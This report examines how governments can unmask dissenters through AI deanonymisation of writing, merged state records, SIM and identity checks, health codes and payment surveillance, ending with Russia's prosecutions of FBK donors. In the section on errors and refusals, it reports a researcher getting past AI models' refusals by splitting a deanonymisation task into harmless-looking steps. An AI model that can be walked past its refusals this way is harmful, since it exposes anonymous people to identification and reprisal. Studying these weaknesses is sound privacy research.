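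The model also found the username behind 31 percent of recent Reddit comments. Its success depended heavily on how much the writer had already published. It identified 69 percent of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in that forum over the past year, and 2 percent of those by people who had not posted there at all. It named none of the conference reviewers whom it had rated completely unfamiliar. Writing an unsigned pamphlet is therefore riskier for a columnist than for a cleaner who has never published anything. Deleting old posts would not protect the columnist from models already trained on them.

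### Joining a state's own records

All these researchers worked from text and public sources. A government also holds tax, travel and phone records, and it may have camera footage and data bought from companies. Suppose someone leaves unsigned leaflets about a hospital's accounts in two towns, a week apart. Phone records show 20,000 phones near the first place that evening and 15,000 near the second, and 40 phones appear on both lists. Tax records show that three of the 40 owners work at the hospital, and a station camera shows one of the three boarding the right train. Together, these records reduce the anonymity set from 20,000 to one, though none of them is about the leaflets.

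In principle, police could always have linked scattered records to a named person. But they would have had to ask each agency for its files, reconcile the formats and find an analyst to write the queries, so they would have kept it for serious crimes. Once the records are joined, an official can type a question in ordinary language, and a language model can translate it into database queries and read the free text in case notes. This takes so little effort that even a leaflet is worth investigating. The official does not need a suspect to begin with, since she can ask who was near two meetings and look into whoever comes up.

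Governments can avoid the courts by buying data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the American government can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. In 1956 Alabama had to ask a court for the NAACP's membership list, which gave the association a chance to refuse. A state that bought the locations of phones at a group's meetings could reconstruct much of its membership without the group knowing.

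Governments have begun to join and search records in this way, though no known programme goes as far as the hypothetical one. In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*, directing federal agencies to share unclassified records with one another. The next month the tax service agreed to supply addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the deportation agency. According to court records, ICE asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people and the tax service matched about 47,000. In November 2025 a federal judge suspended the arrangement because it probably broke the law on taxpayer confidentiality. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department planned to use AI to review student visa holders' social media accounts for apparent support for Hamas. That programme comes closest to policing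 dissent, but it started from a list of known people and looked for opinions, so it did not need to identify anyone.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Whether AI companies can limit such uses became a public dispute in 2026. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, which would shut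 it out of defence work, or use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused, and on 27 February the president ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". If it is illegal, a contract limited to lawful uses would already rule it out. Amodei replied that the law has not caught up. Buying records is legal, and AI can now assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life. The two sides could therefore agree that mass surveillance is illegal and still disagree about whether a particular search counts as mass surveillance.

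The Pentagon's supporters also disputed who should decide how the military uses AI. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. The objection has some force, since nobody elected Anthropic, but the company had little control. Its limit on surveillance was only contractual, and it could not enforce the limit technically or see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. Hegseth also told the company that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, so one firm's refusal was unlikely to prevent much surveillance.

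On 27 August 2026 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law, which it had refused to suspend in April. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, noted that the panel had divided two to one and thought a rehearing was likely. Both cases concern the government's treatment of a supplier, so neither is likely to settle whether officials may use AI to search purchased records about Americans.

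### Errors, refusals and people with few traces

Automated identification can point to the wrong person. When the right name had appeared in the search results but the model gave another answer, Wen and Li found that it named a specific innocent person about four times in five. A court might catch the mistake, but a frozen bank account or a face on a billboard takes effect before anyone checks. Errors also weaken deterrence, because people have less reason to stay at home if the state often punishes those who never protested. A government that wants to deter protest therefore has a reason to identify people accurately.

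Records also go out of date as people move house and change phones, and the tax service could match fewer than 4 percent of the people the deportation agency asked about. False details also provide some protection. When Wen and Li replaced identifying facts in the interviews with plausible false ones, average accuracy fell from 75 to 34 percent, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person.

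Refusals by AI models offer less protection. Li got past them by splitting the task into steps that each looked harmless, and Desai and colleagues found that no model refused more than 2 percent of their requests. In Wen and Li's sample, a privacy instruction reduced accuracy from 75 to 22 percent. But in over a third of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already found it, and anyone who could read the search log would have the name too. Two of their five best set-ups used open-weight models, which a government can download and run on its own computers without asking the developer.

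The best protection against these methods is to have left little to find. In Wen and Li's test, the models confidently and correctly named 51 percent of professors but only 6 percent of actors. A professor's university, field and publications often point to one person, whereas an actor shares each credit with a large cast. The 3.4 percent match rate across Anthropic's real interviews is probably a better guide to how exposed ordinary workers are to a search of the public web, but it is little help in judging their exposure to a search of government files. A typist who copied samizdat and published nothing of her own would be nearly invisible online today, but her phone company, bank and tax office would all have her name.

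## Identity checks for phones, travel and online accounts

A phone company that sells prepaid numbers for cash may know that a phone was near a meeting without knowing whose it was. Identifying the owner then requires linking the phone to other records, which AI has made much easier. If the company has to check every buyer's identity, it has the buyer's name from the start. AI also increases demand for these checks, because it makes fake people easy to create, which gives governments and companies a reason to ask for proof of identity before granting access.

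### Fake people as a reason for checks

Running fake accounts used to take human labour, which limited their number and quality. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues argue in *Personhood credentials* (2024) that AI loosens this limit, because AI-run accounts are cheap and increasingly hard to tell from real ones. In 2017, cruder software submitted nearly 18 million fake comments to an American consultation on internet regulation. Porcelli reports in *Clear Human Web* (2026) that by 2025 programs accounted for more than 53 percent of web traffic. Many of these programs, such as search engines' crawlers, are harmless, but software can now solve the picture puzzles that websites use to keep programs out.

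Photographs of documents are no longer reliable proof of identity, since AI can produce a realistic selfie of someone holding a forged driving licence. To be sure who a user is, a site has to rely on something AI cannot easily fake, such as a state register or a check in person. Adler and colleagues warn that institutions without a better option may tie people's legal identities to complete records of what they do online. In 2024, China's police ministry and internet regulator proposed a national system linking online activity to legal identity.

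### Registered phones

Where the law requires SIM card registration, the seller checks the buyer's identity document and, increasingly, her face or fingerprint. The phone operator already logs her number's calls and approximate locations, and registration adds her name to those records. Police or security officials can ask the operator for that name. Many messaging apps sign users up by phone number, so registration can link those accounts to her name too.

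India tightened its SIM rules in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *New SIM Rules Take Effect Across India* (2026). Nobody may hold more than nine numbers, or six in Jammu and Kashmir, Assam and the north-east, where there is a history of insurgency. Operators had until 30 November to start checking the limit in real time, supported by the telecom department's Digital Intelligence Platform. Operators can enforce a limit per person only if someone counts each customer's numbers across all companies, so the rule pushes the state towards a joint register of who holds which number.

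Other governments are adding biometric checks, which compare a person's face, fingerprints or irises with a stored copy. Egypt's regulator wants operators to verify line holders through their apps (Egypt Independent, *Egypt to introduce biometric verification to address misuse of SIM cards*, 2026). Papua New Guinea is tying SIM cards to its national digital identity over twelve months (Macdonald, *PNG finalizes rules linking SIM cards to SevisPass digital ID*, 2026).

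People do get around these systems. Indonesia had registered 9.3 million SIM cards biometrically by July 2026, but Khalisha (2026), in *Biometric SIM registration hit 9.3 million as govt cracks down on misuse*, reports that some retailers were fraudulently bypassing the procedure. Pakistani officials complain that stolen fingerprints undermine registration there and are considering adding iris scans, according to Macdonald (2026), in *Pakistan weighs iris biometrics for SIM registration as identity theft persists*. A professional fraudster probably knows where to find a dishonest retailer and a nurse who joins a protest group probably doesn't, so the register is likely to be more accurate about the nurse. If she does get a SIM in a stranger's name, investigators will go to the stranger first.

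### Age checks

An age check only has to establish whether a visitor is old enough, but many collect an identity document or a photo of the visitor's face.

From 25 January 2027, New York will require the larger social media platforms to confirm that users are adults before showing them algorithmic feeds. Users who decline will see posts only from accounts they follow or select, in a fixed order, and will get no notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. (*Age assurance rules and data handling for social media platforms*, 2026). Platforms that accept government documents must generally offer another method. *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect* (Alajaji, 2026) lists three age-related California laws due to take effect on 1 January. One of them requires much less personal data, since the operating system passes on the age range that the account holder typed in.

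Age checks that don't require a document still use personal data. Verifymy, an age-check company, can scan a person's face or look up where she has used her email address before, such as with a mortgage provider, according to an executive quoted in *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January* (Vielkind, 2026).

In New York, a platform and any contractor must delete the data from an age check afterwards or remove identifying details from it, according to a Chinese-language guide, *紐約與加州的社群平台年齡確認規則與資料保管* (2026). For five years they must keep a record of the check's date, method and result, tied to the account. This record need not include a name, though the account itself may make the person identifiable.

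Firms that face no such limits often keep much more. The guide reports that the security site KrebsOnSecurity found more than twenty verification companies that stored scans of documents by default, and that clients often had to pay extra to stop them. The site was investigating an apparent theft from IDScan, which scans documents for car rental firms and cannabis shops. A seller claimed to have more than 153 million American and Canadian driving licences from the company. The IDScan case did not involve social media, but a company that checks ages could lose its files in the same way. Porcelli cites a study of American states that require age checks, in which one provider served over 60 percent of the sites that verified visitors. That provider often asked for a face photograph, a government document and the site the person was trying to visit, so it could in principle connect names with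 browsing.

New Yorkers will not have to identify themselves before criticising the mayor, because they can still use a platform if they skip the age check. Their posts may reach fewer strangers, since other users who skip it will see only accounts they have chosen. Florida and Georgia go further by restricting young people's access to social media itself. Mullin (2026) reports in *Two States Can Now Restrict Social Media Access* that federal appeals courts cleared the way for both states to enforce their laws in October 2026. A platform can hardly keep children out without checking adults as well, so how much anonymity users keep in those states depends on how much the check reveals about them.

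### Digital identity wallets

Every European Union member state must offer a free digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is a phone app that holds credentials from the state, including one unique to the holder that contains her identification data. Using the wallet is voluntary. The state keeps its own registry, and companies and agencies that request data from the wallet receive what the holder agrees to share. From 24 December 2026, they must register before requesting data, so the holder can tell who is asking.

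Porcelli explains how the wallet can identify users even when they share no personal details. Suppose a woman uses it to show only that she holds a valid credential, once at a patients' forum and once on a petition site. Both sites receive the same signed credential, so they can compare records and tell that one person visited both. If either site passes the credential to the state, officials can look up whose it is. The wallet could hold many copies and use each one only once. This would stop the two sites from matching her visits, but the state could still match them because it signed every copy.

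A zero-knowledge proof would solve both problems, because it shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The EU's reference wallet app does not yet enable such proofs. The European Commission has urged member states to offer a separate system for proving age alone by the end of 2026. In that system, a provider supplies the user's app with a batch of single-use proofs of age, which sites can check without registering.

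### Red health codes in Henan

Officials can also use an identity system to stop people from travelling. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Chinese cities gave residents coloured health codes on their phones. A green code let people use transport and enter public places, while a red code barred them from both and meant quarantine. In April 2022 four rural banks in Henan province stopped customers from withdrawing their savings. Many of them planned to gather in the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, on 13 June, according to Caixin's *Red Flag in Henan’s Bogus Red Health Codes* (2022).

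Several depositors told Luo (2022) that their health codes were green when they left home and turned red when they scanned in at Zhengzhou's main station. Patricia Thornton, a scholar of Chinese politics, describes people who scanned the code at the station's south exit and then could not leave. Others' codes turned red before they had travelled. One depositor said the codes of four relatives in her household had also turned red, according to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*.

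The city's disciplinary authorities counted 1,317 bank customers with red codes, 446 of whom had already arrived. They blamed two officials, Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin, for ordering the change without authorisation. According to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*, Feng lost his party and government posts, Zhang received a serious warning and a demotion, and the three people who carried out the order received demerits. The city had an interest in blaming a few individuals, and it did not explain in its announcement how they had obtained the banks' customer details.

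The officials did this without advanced AI. They had a list of customers, could change the codes, and could rely on checkpoints that everyone had to pass. They did not need to work out who intended to protest, because they could block everyone on the list. In the crowd model described earlier, red codes let a state punish more people with little effort, because they require no judge or prison cell. Where no bank has a ready-made list, AI could help by compiling one from scattered records.

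However, blocking so many people at once also drew attention. The depositors' complaints became national news, and the household's codes turned green again the same day. Despite the punishments, depositors again reported red codes about three weeks later, and many said the codes turned green as soon as they called the city's hotline, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022).

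### Proving personhood without a name

Adler and colleagues propose keeping fake people off websites with personhood credentials, which are digital proofs that someone is a real, unique person without revealing who they are. The issuer must give each person at most one credential. Holders must be able to use a separate pseudonym at each site, and neither the sites nor the issuer should be able to link these pseudonyms, even if they cooperate.

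To enrol, a woman might show her passport to an issuer, which checks that it has not already given her a credential and then puts one on her phone. When she joins a forum, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof that she holds a valid credential, along with a pseudonym that works only there. If she tries to open a second account, the forum can tell that this credential has already been used there and refuse. She has a different pseudonym at another site, so the two sites cannot match her accounts through the credential.

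This could help dissenters as well as websites. A petition that accepted one signature per credential could show that 10,000 people agreed without naming any of them, which unsigned leaflets cannot do. If people trusted the system enough to sign, the petition would reveal some of the hidden opposition that Kuran described.

Several companies have built related systems. The largest, World, scans people's irises. It announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024 and now says it has verified about 18 million people. In October 2026 it launched tools for banks and AI agents (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*). Sam Altman, who co-founded the company behind World, also runs OpenAI. *Personhood credentials* was written partly by people who worked at OpenAI, but it does not endorse any particular system. World's standard face check runs on the user's phone.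 *BioBind* (2026) describes a draft alternative in which a sealed-off part of a cloud server receives the raw biometric data.

In June 2026, Mozilla and Cloudflare announced PACT, a system that would let browsers present anonymous credentials based on something scarce, such as a subscription or phone number. A bot operator would pay no more for these than anyone else. Porcelli's proposal starts from the EU wallet instead. A person shows her credential to one issuer, which uses blind signatures to sign a limited number of tokens without seeing them. Her browser then uses one token at each site, and the site's operator learns only that an issuer they trust has vouched for someone.

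### How personhood credentials fail

An issuer and a site can together undermine anonymity by comparing when tokens were collected and used, even if neither can read the tokens. Suppose an issuer has supplied 50,000 people this month. A token arrives at a site for whistleblowers at 14:05, and the issuer logged only two people collecting tokens in the previous five minutes. If the whistleblower collected hers just before using it, she is one of two possible people instead of one of 50,000. Porcelli's remedy is to collect tokens well in advance. An issuer could also sign one person's tokens with a special key to recognise them later, so her browser should accept only the key the issuer publishes for everyone.

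Cryptography cannot protect someone whom an officer forces to unlock her phone. If she has a fixed pseudonym for each site, the officer can also open the forum and see which account is hers. Porcelli's tokens avoid that problem because each is a new random value, but a site that uses them cannot recognise a returning abuser.

People can also lend or sell their credentials. Idena, an earlier system, required its members to prove they were human by all taking tests at the same time. Porcelli cites research which found that by May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40 percent of its accounts, and that most of the hidden pools were run by "puppeteers" who at best paid members for access. A government could also order its employees to hand over their credentials and use them to sign petitions supporting it. Each signature would belong to a real person, but the total would overstate support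 for the petition.

An issuer can also refuse a whole group. Adler and colleagues warn that a hostile government might suppress credible dissent by limiting who can get credentials, and note that around 850 million people have no official identity document. The EU wallet would leave out residents of non-EU countries and anyone without a suitable device. Under Porcelli's design, a state that revoked someone's credential would stop her from collecting more tokens. Her existing tokens would expire when the issuer changed its key, so if the key changed monthly, she could lose access to every participating site within a month. The effect would be much like that of a red health code, but less conspicuous.

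Adler and colleagues recommend several independent issuers, so that someone refused by one can go to another. This weakens the limit on fake accounts, since a site that accepts five issuers, each allowing one account per person, lets someone open up to five. The recommendation also depends on sites being allowed to accept issuers that the government does not control, and a government willing to exclude a whole group could forbid that.

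## Financial surveillance rules and AI monitoring of payments

Governments required identity checks for payments long before they required them for phones or websites. The main American law, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, requires banks to keep records about their customers and report some customer activity to the government. Software can now search such records for patterns that no clerk would notice. The case for using it is serious, because anonymous payments help money launderers, tax evaders and traffickers as well as dissenters.

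### From the bank to the police

Suppose the nurses at a hospital start a strike fund. The treasurer opens an account, and the bank checks her identity under know-your-customer rules, which legally require financial firms to verify who their customers are. One colleague gives $40 by card. The colleague's bank records the payment but sends nothing to the government. Others drop cash into a bucket at a rally, and the treasurer takes $11,000 in cash to the bank.

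That deposit triggers a currency transaction report, which banks must file when someone deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. According to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by Congress's auditors at GAO, the report includes the name, address and taxpayer number of the person at the counter and identifies anyone she is acting for, but contains nothing about the colleagues who put cash in the bucket. If she splits the money into smaller deposits to avoid the report, she commits a crime even if the money is legal, and the bank should file a suspicious activity report. Banks typically file these for suspect transactions of $5,000 or more, and they are not allowed to tell the customer.

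Suspicious activity reports and currency reports both go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the American financial intelligence unit. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million currency reports. Reports on foreign accounts and other matters bring the total to about 28.7 million, or 78,000 a day. Staff at 464 federal, state and local agencies can search them. They ran 2.5 million searches with FinCEN's own tool, and agencies with more direct access ran another 61 million. As of March 2023, nine federal agencies could copy the reports into their own systems. GAO notes that FinCEN does not track what these agencies do with the copies, although they must keep logs.

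Investigators can also ask banks for information about suspects. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN sent banks 1,065 police requests about 6,883 people or firms suspected of terrorism or money laundering, and the banks reported 64,259 matches, an average of about nine per suspect.

For other records, the important ruling is *United States v. Miller* (1976). The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches does not cover a customer's bank records because the customer has already shared the information with the bank. Gladstein objects that the government can therefore collect bank data without a warrant. A 1978 law gives customers notice of many federal requests, but it has wide exceptions. Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group, describes a 2026 congressional letter asking the Government Accountability Office to look into customers who never learn that an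 agency took their records, and FBI demands for records without a judge's approval.

The NAACP could withhold its members' names because it held the list itself. Banks also have records of who donated to the nurses by card. A bank has little reason to contest a request for those donors' names, and the donors and the treasurer may never learn that someone made one.

### How inflation lowers the threshold

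The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold for currency reports in 1972 and has never raised it. GAO calculates that it would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if it had kept up with prices. If prices have risen by about 3 percent a year since then, it would now be close to $80,000, and a $10,000 cash deposit that a bank must report today is worth about $1,250 in 1972 dollars. At 3 percent inflation, the real value of a fixed threshold halves every 23 years, so surveillance widens without anyone voting for it.

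The Montgomery boycott spent nearly $1,800 a week on transport, which would be more than $20,000 today because prices have risen about twelvefold. A bank would have to report anyone who deposited that much in cash.

GAO found that linking the reporting threshold to inflation would have cut the number of currency reports by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014. ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) describes a bill that would raise the threshold to $30,000 and adjust it every five years. *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reports that FinCEN's director told lawmakers in July 2026 that officials might act. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said much the same in September, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). In real terms, even $30,000 would be less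 than half the 1972 threshold. Banks would also still keep records of every deposit, which investigators could request.

In November 2026, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve dropped a plan to lower the threshold for keeping identifying records of some cross-border transfers to $250. FinCEN also abandoned a similar change to the "travel rule", which requires firms to pass identifying details along with a transfer. Both thresholds stay at $3,000, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). Later that month, FinCEN proposed to end the requirement to recheck who owns a business each time it opens another account. Gayed's *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times* (2026) estimates the burden of these checks from FinCEN's figures.

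Near the Mexican border, however, the government has tightened the rules. Blankenship (2026) explains in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* that certain money transfer and cheque-cashing businesses in Texas and New Mexico must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, notes that the government first set the threshold at $200 and raised it after public protest and a lawsuit. People who use these businesses often have no bank account, so the rules mostly expose poorer customers.

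### International standards and the European cash ceiling

Similar rules exist in most countries because of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards for customer checks, record keeping and reporting. It cannot make law, but it reviews countries and publicly lists those that fall short, which makes foreign banks wary of them. Gladstein objects that China, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Turkey helped shape these standards as members. The FATF suspended Russia in 2023, but his objection still applies to the other three. A dictatorship that follows the standards collects the same records as a democracy but lacks the courts that might limit their use.

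The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) will apply from 10 July 2027. It replaces national rules which, according to International Banker's *One Rulebook, One Supervisor* (2026), differed so much between member states that criminals could exploit the gaps. The regulation bars traders from accepting or making cash payments above €10,000 and lets member states set a lower limit, according to CMS's *New limit to large cash payments and prohibition of anonymous instruments* (2026). The limit does not apply to private sales, such as one person selling a car to another, or to bank deposits, as McGuinness (2024) explained for the European Commission. Firms covered by the regulation must also check the customer's identity in some cash transactions from €3,000, according to the Serbian report *Sledeće godine EU ograničava iznose koje trgovci mogu prihvatiti u gotovini* (2026).

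Mondaq reports that the regulation also bans anonymous crypto accounts and bars crypto firms from handling privacy coins, which hide who paid whom. It applies to firms that hold or exchange coins for customers, but not to people who keep coins in their own software. Nonnemann writes in *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing* that the regulation gives customers some safeguards when firms process their data automatically.

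### The decline of cash

A €10,000 cash ceiling would hardly affect fundraising through small sales, such as the Club from Nowhere's pies. The fall in everyday cash use matters more. In the United States, Federal Reserve surveys show that cash's share of payments fell from 26 percent in 2019 to about 14 percent in 2024. In the euro area, European Central Bank surveys found that cash's share of payments in shops and similar places fell from 72 percent to 52 percent over the same period.

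Most of these people probably switched because cards and phones were convenient, and the pandemic sped up the change. But the effect on the nurses' bucket is the same as if a law had banned it. A colleague who no longer carries cash will offer to pay by phone, and her bank will have a record of the gift.

### From fixed rules to patterns across banks

Banks have mostly monitored payments with fixed rules, such as an alert for any account that empties within a day of a large deposit. Criminals can learn the rules and avoid triggering them. Suppose a drug dealer gives ten people $9,000 each. Each person deposits the money at a different bank, then sends it to one of three accounts elsewhere, whose owners pass it on to a company. Each of the ten banks has a record of only one modest deposit and one transfer. Someone who could see all the payments would notice the money spreading out and coming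 back together.

Machine learning models learn to find such patterns from examples. In a graph neural network, the most successful type in the experiments below, each account is a point and each payment is a line between two points. The software describes each account with numbers, such as how many people pay it and how quickly the money leaves. It then repeatedly updates each account's numbers using those of the accounts it trades with. After two rounds, an account's numbers also reflect accounts two payments away, and the model uses these numbers to calculate the account's risk score.

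In *Project Aurora* (2023), the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, compared fixed rules with four kinds of model for detecting money laundering. Because real payment data are sensitive, the project team invented two months of transactions between 155,250 people and businesses using 29 financial institutions in six countries, and planted laundering schemes among the transactions. The team ran each method on data from one institution, one country, and all six countries.

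Fixed rules applied within single institutions found at most 25 percent of the launderers, and machine learning models found more than twice as many. With data from all six countries, the graph neural network found about 80 percent. Compared with fixed rules in single institutions, it also cut false alarms by about 40 percent within single institutions and about 75 percent at the national level.

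These figures may well overstate how the models would perform in practice. The team designed the schemes from known techniques, left no gaps in the data and assumed that criminals would not change their methods, although real launderers would. The team also tried to protect privacy by encrypting all the data so that software could analyse it without decrypting it. The encrypted files were too large to process, so the team combined less demanding methods instead. Detection in the tests was best when the most data was pooled in one place, which would also give whoever ran the system the fullest record of who pays whom.

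### False alarms in Project Hertha

*Project Hertha*, a larger test by the BIS and the Bank of England, measured how much the operator of a national payment system could add to what banks find by themselves. It used 1.8 million invented accounts, 308 million transactions and 2,000 laundering schemes. The operator had only the time, amount and purpose of each payment, and code numbers in place of the two parties' names.

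Banks alone found 44 percent of the illicit accounts, and the payment system alone found 39 percent. When banks used the system's risk scores in their own models, they found 49 percent. For types of scheme new to the models, the share found rose from 33 to 41 percent. The average gain was modest, but accuracy doubled for some schemes that ran through many banks.

False alarms depend on how many accounts the operator flags. When the payment system flagged only the riskiest 0.2 percent of accounts, 5 percent of the flags were wrong. When it flagged enough accounts to catch 51 percent of the illicit ones, 73 percent were wrong. In a country with 50 million accounts, one in a hundred of them illicit, the same error rates would mean that the strict setting wrongly flagged 5,000 customers and missed about four-fifths of the illicit accounts. The loose setting would wrongly flag about 690,000 customers.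 Even the loose setting may be more accurate than current practice, since the BIS cites reports that up to 95 percent of the alerts in many banks are false. A bank employee also investigates a flagged account first, although a bank that fears a fine may find it simpler to close the account.

Hertha's models worked far better when they were trained on confirmed cases. Without these, the payment system found only 6 percent of the illicit accounts. The choice of examples therefore determines what the software finds. If a government supplied a list of people who had donated to a banned organisation, the same method would search for accounts like theirs. Hiding names from the payment operator would not protect those donors, because their banks know who they are. Honest fundraising may also resemble laundering, since some of the schemes in Hertha had many accounts paying into one, as a strike fund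 does.

### The case for identifying payers

These rules target crime on a very large scale. The BIS cites estimates that criminals launder 2 to 5 percent of world output every year, or $2 trillion to $5 trillion, but warns that the amount is hard to measure. Sanctions also depend on banks knowing their customers, since a bank cannot block a listed arms dealer without knowing which account is his.

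Identifiable payments also help theft victims recover money. In fiscal 2025, people and firms reported $362.6 million in thefts, mostly online frauds, to FinCEN's rapid response programme. Its partners froze $182.2 million, which they could not have done had the thieves taken cash, and returned $95.5 million.

Investigators use the reports. The FBI arrested 5,957 people connected with the reports in fiscal 2025. Reports had named people under investigation in 48 percent of active cases in the FBI's organised drug crime programme and 27 percent in its public corruption programme. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, searched the reports in 94 percent of their cases and want to keep the reporting threshold low. Half of the currency reports they used were for amounts below about $12,500, according to the IRS, so a $30,000 threshold would have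 removed most of them.

Anonymity is also most useful to people who can afford it. They can use a shell company, a firm with no real business that holds money or property for someone else. According to GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026), American companies usually do not have to name their owners publicly. The Treasury began to collect owners' names in 2024 and gave six law enforcement agencies access. Accounting Today's *FinCEN reduced access to beneficial ownership information* describes the lawsuits and industry opposition that followed, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Someone who owns a house in Miami through a company may therefore not appear in any public register, even though an ordinary customer has to show identification to open a bank account.

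Rich donors can also stay anonymous, since some American non-profit groups may spend money on elections without publicly naming their donors. The law of private association protects them. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court relied on the NAACP's case when it stopped California from routinely collecting the names of charities' largest donors. The foundation that sued had ties to the billionaire Koch family. The same rule protects both a cook in Montgomery and a billionaire, who has much more influence to conceal. Identification can therefore act as a check on power if it applies to people with that kind of influence.

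### How much crime the rules stop

The direct results of financial surveillance look small compared with estimates of crime. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimates that countries recover less than 2 percent of illicit money, according to the BIS. Gladstein points to the FinCEN Files, a 2020 leak of suspicious activity reports showing that Western banks were involved in moving hundreds of billions of dollars of dirty money. In such cases, the bank had often identified the customer and filed a report but kept the account open.

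Reports turn up in most IRS cases but start few of them. FinCEN says that 11.7 percent of new IRS criminal investigations in fiscal 2025 began with a report. Of those, 89.3 percent began with a suspicious activity report and 9.2 percent with a currency report, so the 21.5 million currency reports started only about one investigation in a hundred. Cato Institute's *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century* reports that 0.013 percent of suspicious activity reports cite terrorism and 0.04 percent cite human trafficking. At current volumes, that is about 600 and 1,900 reports a year. These shares are tiny, but a single report about trafficking could matter a great deal.

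These figures are not enough to judge how well the rules work, because they leave out deterrence. A dealer who keeps his business small because he cannot bank the proceeds leaves no record, and neither does a protester who stays at home. Researchers would need to compare similar places with and without the rules, which is difficult because nearly every country has adopted them.

The costs are easier to count, though most estimates come from interested parties. In a letter to FinCEN, the House Financial Services Committee (2026) put American compliance costs at $59 billion a year, a figure from a study for LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services. The committee also wrote that 4 percent of suspicious activity reports lead to a follow-up from law enforcement, based on a 2018 study by a bank lobby group. GAO's figures are more reliable. From 2014 to 2023, police agencies used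 FinCEN's portal to open about 5.4 percent of the currency reports filed in that period. This excludes agencies' use of their own copies.

The committee concludes that the government should collect fewer reports and that banks should use AI throughout their monitoring. Fewer reports would leave officials less to search. Better software could prevent false alarms about many innocent customers, but it could also end the practical obscurity of the suspicious activity reports already on file, because these contain written accounts of what customers did and a language model can process millions of them.

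## Payment records used against political movements

Investigators can search payment records for a political movement's supporters much as they search for money launderers. A government can then prosecute those supporters, freeze the movement's accounts, or punish a few donors to frighten others. The best-documented case is Russia, where the authorities have used bank records to prosecute more than 200 people for donations that often totaled less than $30 per person.

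### From a web address to a list of donors

The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny founded the Anti-Corruption Foundation, known by its Russian initials FBK. In June 2021 a Moscow court declared it an extremist organisation. After the ruling took effect on 4 August, anyone who gave it money risked up to eight years in prison.

The foundation had already closed its old donation accounts. On 5 August it asked supporters to give through Stripe, an American payment company. Mediazona's *76 criminal cases and counting* (2025), an investigation by an independent Russian news outlet, explains why this seemed safe. Stripe was unlikely to answer questions from Moscow, and a donor's Russian bank was not supposed to see who finally received the money. The authorities still got from the payments to the donors' names, in four steps:

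1. Some bank statements gave the foundation away. On the first day, they showed the text "WORLD.FBK.IN", part of the foundation's web address. Stripe had probably copied it from a settings field that the foundation had filled in. Navalny's team soon corrected the mistake, but the banks kept the records.
2. The labelled payments shared a code. Card payment records include a merchant ID, which points to the recipient. Investigators noticed the same ID, V2NI29SJROMGYKY, on payments to the foundation, including those without the web address.
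3. The financial watchdog searched for the code. Rosfinmonitoring, Russia's counterpart to FinCEN, has access to all bank transactions. It collected the matching payments and passed the data to the Interior Ministry and the security service, the FSB.
4. The police built a case against each donor. They searched homes and looked for older donations, social media posts and private messages about politics, to show that the donor must have known where the money was going.

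At the trial of Grigory Kunis, a St Petersburg businessman, a Rosfinmonitoring official confirmed that the agency and the police had investigated a merchant account together to identify everyone who had paid into it, according to Mediazona's *The 225 donor cases* (2026). An ordinary database query can do this by listing every payment with a given code, and Mediazona does not report any use of AI.

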